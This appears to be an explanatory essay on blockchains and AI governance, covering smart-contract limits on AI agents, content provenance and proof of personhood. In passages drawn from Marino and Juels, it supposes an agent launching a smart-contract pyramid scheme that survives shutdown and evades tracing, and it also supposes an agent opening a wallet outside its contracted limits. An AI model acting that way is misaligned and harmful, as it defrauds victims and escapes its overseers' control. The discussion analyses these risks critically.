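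Enforcement would be much harder for a robot than for a payment. Ethereum added a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds in 2024, so OpenMind's robot would have taken in new sensor data a dozen times while it waited for one approval. The robot would also need hardware that stopped its motors from moving without that approval. To keep a robot arm away from people, an engineer would do better to set a limit in the motor controller, which can respond in milliseconds.

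### Whether irreversible execution helps

Smart contracts might not restrain AI well enough, and they could also make it more dangerous. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that these technologies would give AI agents ways to do harm that ordinary money doesn't.

Their main example is an agent with some cryptocurrency and an instruction to increase it. The agent decides to launch a pyramid scheme in the form of a smart contract. Marino and Juels expect three difficulties:

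- **Autonomy.** No bank can freeze the scheme and nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep attracting victims even after someone shuts the agent down.
- **Anonymity.** Blockchain addresses don't carry names, so investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent was responsible.
- **Automaticity.** The agent can use its profits to offer rewards that a smart contract pays automatically. Accomplices don't have to trust the agent, or know that it is one.

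This is mostly a forecast. The best-known real case in the paper is Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that received some of a joke cryptocurrency called $GOAT and promoted it. Its holdings rose above $1 million. The case shows that an agent can acquire resources this way, but not that it will use them to hurt anyone. Marino and Juels point out that an agent might learn to use a blockchain without anyone giving it access, since all it needs for an address is a pair of digital keys. The café owner's assistant can't easily open a bank account, but it could create a wallet outside the contract and take payments there.

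Juels had raised a similar worry in *What can blockchain do for AI?*, a Blockworks opinion piece warning that smart contracts with access to LLMs through oracles could pay bounties for serious crimes. Juels thought such contracts weren't possible yet and suggested building safety checks into the oracles so that they could refuse to confirm that a crime had taken place. But someone would have to decide which events the oracles should refuse to confirm, so this remedy also brings back discretion.

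Berg and his co-authors rely on smart contracts being tamper-proof, which protects the limits a user sets on an agent. Marino and Juels fear this property because it protects a pyramid scheme run by an agent equally well.

The café owner wants a limit that the assistant can't change. Code can provide one, because the assistant can't persuade it to make an exception, as it might persuade a bank clerk. But the owner also wants to be able to reverse payments. If the assistant pays the mill's invoice twice, a card company may return the money, but on a blockchain the owner has to hope that the mill will. The less reliable the assistant is, the more often the owner will need to undo a payment. The claim that LLMs are unpredictable therefore supports both setting fixed limits and avoiding irreversible payments.

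A smart contract can combine a firm limit with a chance to correct mistakes. For instance, it could hold every payment above $50 for a day so the owner could cancel it. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, and the owner would have to check the queue. Marino and Juels recommend research into safeguards of this kind, including reversible transactions, kill switches and a requirement for a second signature. They also recommend spending limits, so they agree with Berg's school on the most useful part of its proposal. But the other safeguards would all let somebody intervene, so a smart contract that used them would differ much less from a regulator.

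Crypto already involves more discretion than either side's argument suggests. The issuers of major stablecoins such as USDC and Tether can freeze selected funds, and exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can identify and block customers. The ledger isn't always final either. In 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's community agreed to a change that returned the money. Marino and Juels acknowledge that such exceptions weaken their case, because people can sometimes stop or reverse the harm. It is also harder to argue that blockchains provide rules without rulers when people can intervene in these ways.

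### Berg's 2026 book

In the 2026 book *Artificial Intelligence*, Berg returns to the question of who should set the rules for AI. The book proposes polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make and enforce rules and no single body controls everything. It favours pluralism, due process and people's ability to contest decisions over precautionary control. One chapter treats alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend, as an institutional problem. That fits the 2023 paper's approach of putting rules around the machine without first trying to perfect it.

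Neither the publisher's description nor the chapter titles mention blockchain, so they give no sign that it still has a special role in Berg's account of AI governance, though it could easily have a minor one. In a polycentric system, the café's assistant might be subject to the owner's spending limit, the AI company's terms of use, the bank's fraud checks and the courts. A smart contract could enforce the spending limit, and other users could choose different limits or do without a blockchain. Other writers on polycentric AI governance propose smart contracts as a way for affected groups to set their own requirements without waiting for a distant policymaker.

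But due process fits poorly with the 2023 argument for code that leaves no room for discretion. To contest a decision, people need someone who can hear their complaint and change the result. A smart contract allows this only if its code lets a person or a court override it.

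## Proving where content came from and who is human

The café owner's assistant might check an invoice against photos of the delivery, but a dishonest supplier can now make those photos with AI. AI can also run thousands of accounts that pass for separate customers or voters. Some crypto supporters propose a single remedy for both problems. The Milken Institute, for example, imagines people signing content on a blockchain with World ID, a digital identity that uses biometric features to show that its holder is human.

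Berg does not seem to have published a developed argument about how to prove where content came from or who is human. The publisher's description of Berg's 2026 book mentions interpretability, the future of work and the open-source commons, but not deepfakes or proof of personhood. Berg and the RMIT group did write earlier about two components of such proof: dated records of files, and forms of identity that the state doesn't control.

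### What Berg and the RMIT group proposed

In his 2018 keynote, *Blockchains as a tool to govern the creation of knowledge*, Berg described an academic journal as a club whose members write, review and read its papers, and complained that publishers charge for access while academics review for free. The RMIT group proposed a token called JournalCoin. Subscribers would pay with it, and reviewers and cited authors would earn it.

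In the same talk, Berg described how an author could prove when a paper existed. The author signs the file with a digital key and records its hash on a blockchain. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. In his slides, Berg calls this "absolute proof of publication date" and recommends it to scientists racing to make a discovery.

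That claim is too strong, because nobody can read a paper from its hash. The record proves that somebody had the file by that date, not that they published it. It doesn't prove authorship either, because a plagiarist could register a stolen draft before the author does. A scientist could also register two papers, one reporting that a drug works and one reporting that it doesn't, then reveal only the one that turns out to be right. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 (2¹⁰) hashes would cover every combination of answers.

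JournalCoin was also meant to verify copyright. Some economists have since proposed something similar for AI training data, using non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique tokens that can represent ownership of a work. An AI company could look up the owner of each work, and a smart contract would pay the royalty. Following Coase, they argue that finding and paying millions of owners one by one costs too much. But two people can issue NFTs for the same picture, and somebody has to decide who made it. The proposal's supporters acknowledge this and would leave such disputes to arbitrators and courts.

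The group's work on identity had a different purpose, which was to give people more control over what they disclose. Berg, Davidson and Potts held a workshop on decentralised identity in 2017, which Campus Morning Mail reported in *Planning to replace the state with the blockchain*. They objected that most commercial transactions require identity documents that the state has largely monopolised, such as passports and driver licences, and argued that a blockchain could give people this control. Their idea resembles self-sovereign identity, which Giannopoulou and Wang (2021) define in their paper of that name as an identity system that operates independently of outside companies and governments.

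Allen, Berg and Davidson returned to the theme in *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020), which presents blockchain, AI and cryptography as ways for people to recapture individual freedoms. The notes to a podcast interview with Berg and Allen, also called *New Technologies of Freedom* (2020), list "anonymized identification systems" among the technologies that challenge the state. The group wanted people to be able to prove things about themselves without asking a government. Telling people apart from machines is a separate task, although it can use some of the same tools.

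### A photograph of a flood

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge at 3 pm.

1. The camera computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key stored inside the camera.
2. The photographer's phone sends the hash to a blockchain, which records it at 3.05 pm.
3. A newspaper publishes the picture with the signature attached.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again, checks the signature against the camera's public key, and looks up the record on the blockchain.

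If everything matches, the reader knows that a device holding that key signed this exact file, and that the file existed by 3.05 pm. A forger can't substitute another picture, because finding a second file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256, a common hash function.

The reader still doesn't know that the bridge flooded. The photographer could have pointed the camera at an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the camera would have signed that too. The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet* summarises a 2022 workshop where participants raised this trick. For such reasons, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a leading technical standard for these labels, claims only to give information about an image's origins, not to verify that the image is truthful.

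The recorded time, 3.05 pm, is also only the latest time the photographer could have taken the picture. Shapiro, Alpturer and colleagues (2024), in *I Wasn't There*, a Princeton white paper on blockchains and fake media, apply this to alibis. Someone accused of a crime on Tuesday can show that on Tuesday they registered a photo of themselves somewhere else, but they might have taken it on Monday.

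Charles Bennett of IBM worked on a way to fix the earliest time as well, after people alleged that video evidence in the O. J. Simpson murder trial was fake. Kidnappers photograph a hostage holding today's newspaper, which shows that the picture isn't older than the paper. Combining this with a recorded hash gives

newspaper printed ≤ photo taken ≤ hash recorded.

A forger can paste a newspaper into an old photo, so Bennett proposed moving a laser at random across the subject during filming and frequently recording hashes. The forger would then have only seconds to fake each stretch of video. This was a strong defence when convincing fakes took days to make, but it will presumably weaken as AI generates video faster.

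Editing is a more routine problem, because the hash no longer matches if the newspaper crops the picture. C2PA lets each editor attach another signed record, so the reader sees a chain of changes. But phones automatically adjust the lighting in almost every photo, and the workshop's participants worried that people would tire of "manipulated" labels, as they have of cookie banners.

An unsigned photo may be genuine. An eyewitness whose old phone can't sign photos might take the best picture of a flood. If readers came to treat signatures as a mark of truth, a mayor who wanted to deny the flood could dismiss that picture as a fake.

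Looking more carefully is a poor alternative. In a Royal Society survey, most participants failed to pick out a high-quality deepfake of Tom Cruise even after being warned that one of the videos was altered. Starling Lab (2024) therefore recommends no longer assuming photos are real until proven fake, and instead asking who vouches for each one. That seems sensible for a newsroom, but it puts the burden of proof on witnesses without a well-known organisation behind them.

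### What a blockchain adds to a signature

The signature shows who signed the flood photo and that nobody has changed it since. The blockchain adds a timestamp that the signer can't backdate. If a thief stole the camera's key in June, signed a fake and dated it May, readers could still trust the photos whose hashes were on the blockchain in May. With signatures alone, they would have to doubt everything the camera had ever signed.

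This is useful, but other systems can do it. Bennett's original design sent the hashes to a trusted repository, and Bennett only later suggested that a blockchain could replace it. In the keynote, Berg listed the complaint that blockchains are "unnecessary" because better databases exist and trusted third parties "aren't that bad". Berg answered that blockchains had proved that a distributed ledger could work, and that economists could use them to study how ledgers shape society. Neither point is a reason to choose a blockchain over a repository.

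The better answer comes from the group's general argument about records that rival parties both accept. A photographer who captures police beating a protester may not want the only dated record of the photo to be in a database that the government can order someone to alter. An uncontroversial photo, such as a picture of a cat, doesn't need that protection.

A blockchain can also hold a directory of public keys. UNSW BusinessThink's *Could decentralised identities put a stop to deepfakes?* describes a decentralised identifier as a pointer on a blockchain, represented by a public key that its owner can share. Anyone can create one, so by itself it proves nothing. Hügli and Kaminski, in *Blockchain Sovereignty*, compare a new identifier to an empty envelope that gains value as employers, universities and governments add statements about its owner. Readers can check who issued a statement and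 whether the issuer has withdrawn it, but they still have to trust the issuer.

Shapiro and colleagues also consider whether a blockchain could settle whether a video is real. Its users could pay a group of validators to hire forensic experts and vote on the answer. But a validator could keep the money meant for the expert and vote at random. The vote would be an oracle's report that somebody else has to check, like the courier's scan in the café example.

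### One person, one account

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts and passes them off as different people. If 1,000 residents vote online on how to spend a town's money, someone with 1,001 accounts can outvote all of them. Blockchains are especially exposed because anyone can create as many addresses as they like. Berg, Allen and Aaron Lane wrote about airdrops in *Why airdrop cryptocurrency tokens?* (2023). These token giveaways tempt people to claim several shares.

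Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. It differs from legal identity, which a bank needs so that a court can find a borrower who doesn't repay. It also differs from reputation, which is a record of past conduct that companies and AI agents can have too. Proof that an account belongs to a unique human doesn't show that the person is honest.

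*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that governments or other trusted institutions issue digital credentials that let users show websites they are people, not AIs, without disclosing personal information. Such a system could be local or global and wouldn't have to use biometrics. It wouldn't necessarily need a blockchain either, since the website has to trust the issuer anyway.

**Renting out a credential.** *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Bots couldn't solve the puzzles at the time, and hardly anyone could solve two sets at once.

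Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts by locking up 20% of each user's rewards. Withdrawing them cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who still knew the key could withdraw the rewards right after the sale, which made buying an account risky.

But this didn't stop operators from renting accounts. They paid users to turn up and solve the puzzles, and controlled the accounts the rest of the time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and just three controlled about 19%. Some of these pools were cooperative, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found that operators controlled most of them. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman also holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure, though Idena later adopted a new design.

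The accounts did belong to real, separate people, so the proof of personhood worked as designed, but it didn't show that those people were making their own decisions. The result is awkward for the RMIT group's view of blockchains as an alternative to hierarchies. Idena's rules treated everyone equally, but something like large firms still formed, because running many accounts had economies of scale that the blockchain didn't remove.

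Idena's rewards were worth $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work. At those rates, someone could hire 1,000 people for $2,000 to $14,000 a round. That would deter most spammers, but not someone trying to swing a vote over millions of dollars.

**Lending a credential to an AI agent.** Suppose a music fan gives an AI agent her credential and asks it to buy concert tickets. The seller allows two per person, and the agent buys two. The limit still works, because the seller wanted to ration tickets and didn't care who filled in the form. If she then lets the agent use the credential to chat on a dating site, the site's check no longer ensures that other users are talking to a person, even though the credential is genuine and she is the only person using it.

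A credential can therefore limit how much each person gets, but it can't show who is typing. A site could demand a live face scan with every message, but that would be intrusive and tiresome. AI also makes renting accounts more profitable, because an operator with 1,000 of them used to need staff to make them sound like different people, and an LLM can now do that cheaply.

### The cost to privacy

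Berg has long written about privacy and published a book on the classical liberal case for it in 2018. Provenance records could greatly harm privacy. They can include the time, the place, the device and the uploader's internet address, details that are as useful to police looking for someone who filmed them as they are to a fact-checker. Shapiro and colleagues warn that such systems may unintentionally produce "digital surveillance states".

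Putting only the hash on a blockchain keeps the picture secret, but a key that signs many pictures links them together. If somebody later identifies the key's owner, they can trace all those pictures to that person, and nobody can delete the records. A photographer could use a new key for each picture, but would lose the benefit of a known name.

Proof of personhood has a similar tension. Goodell and Aste (2019), in *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture*, argue that people must be able to create several unrelated identities, because they manage their information differently in different settings. A limit of one account per person seems to rule that out. Cryptography partly solves this. The user's software combines a secret with the website's name and hashes the result, which gives the user the same pseudonym every time on one site and an unrelated one on every other site. The site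 can then refuse a second account without learning who the user is. But a teacher who wants to ask about an illness from a separate account on the same forum still can't create one.

This is still much better than making everyone use their real name. In 2012, South Korea's constitutional court struck down the country's compulsory real-name system for online comments. There was clearer evidence that the rule discouraged people from taking part than that it improved what they wrote. Makridis (2026) argues in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* that proof of personhood and related tools can separate authentication from public identification, so that a site could hold people accountable without publishing their names. But sites might start asking for credentials they don't need. A speaker at a 2025 KuppingerCole industry panel warned against a "papers please" internet where people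 constantly have to prove who they are.

It is hard to tell how widely people use any of this. The same speaker said the industry was still moving into proof of personhood. Pfeiffer and Krishna wrote *Restoring Trust in the Age of Deepfakes* after Google released its Veo 3 video model in 2025, and they were still only proposing a blockchain system for authenticating media. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative has attracted members such as the BBC, the New York Times and Nikon, but its membership doesn't show how many readers check a label. Counting verified accounts could mislead too, since Idena's count would have included every account that an operator was renting.
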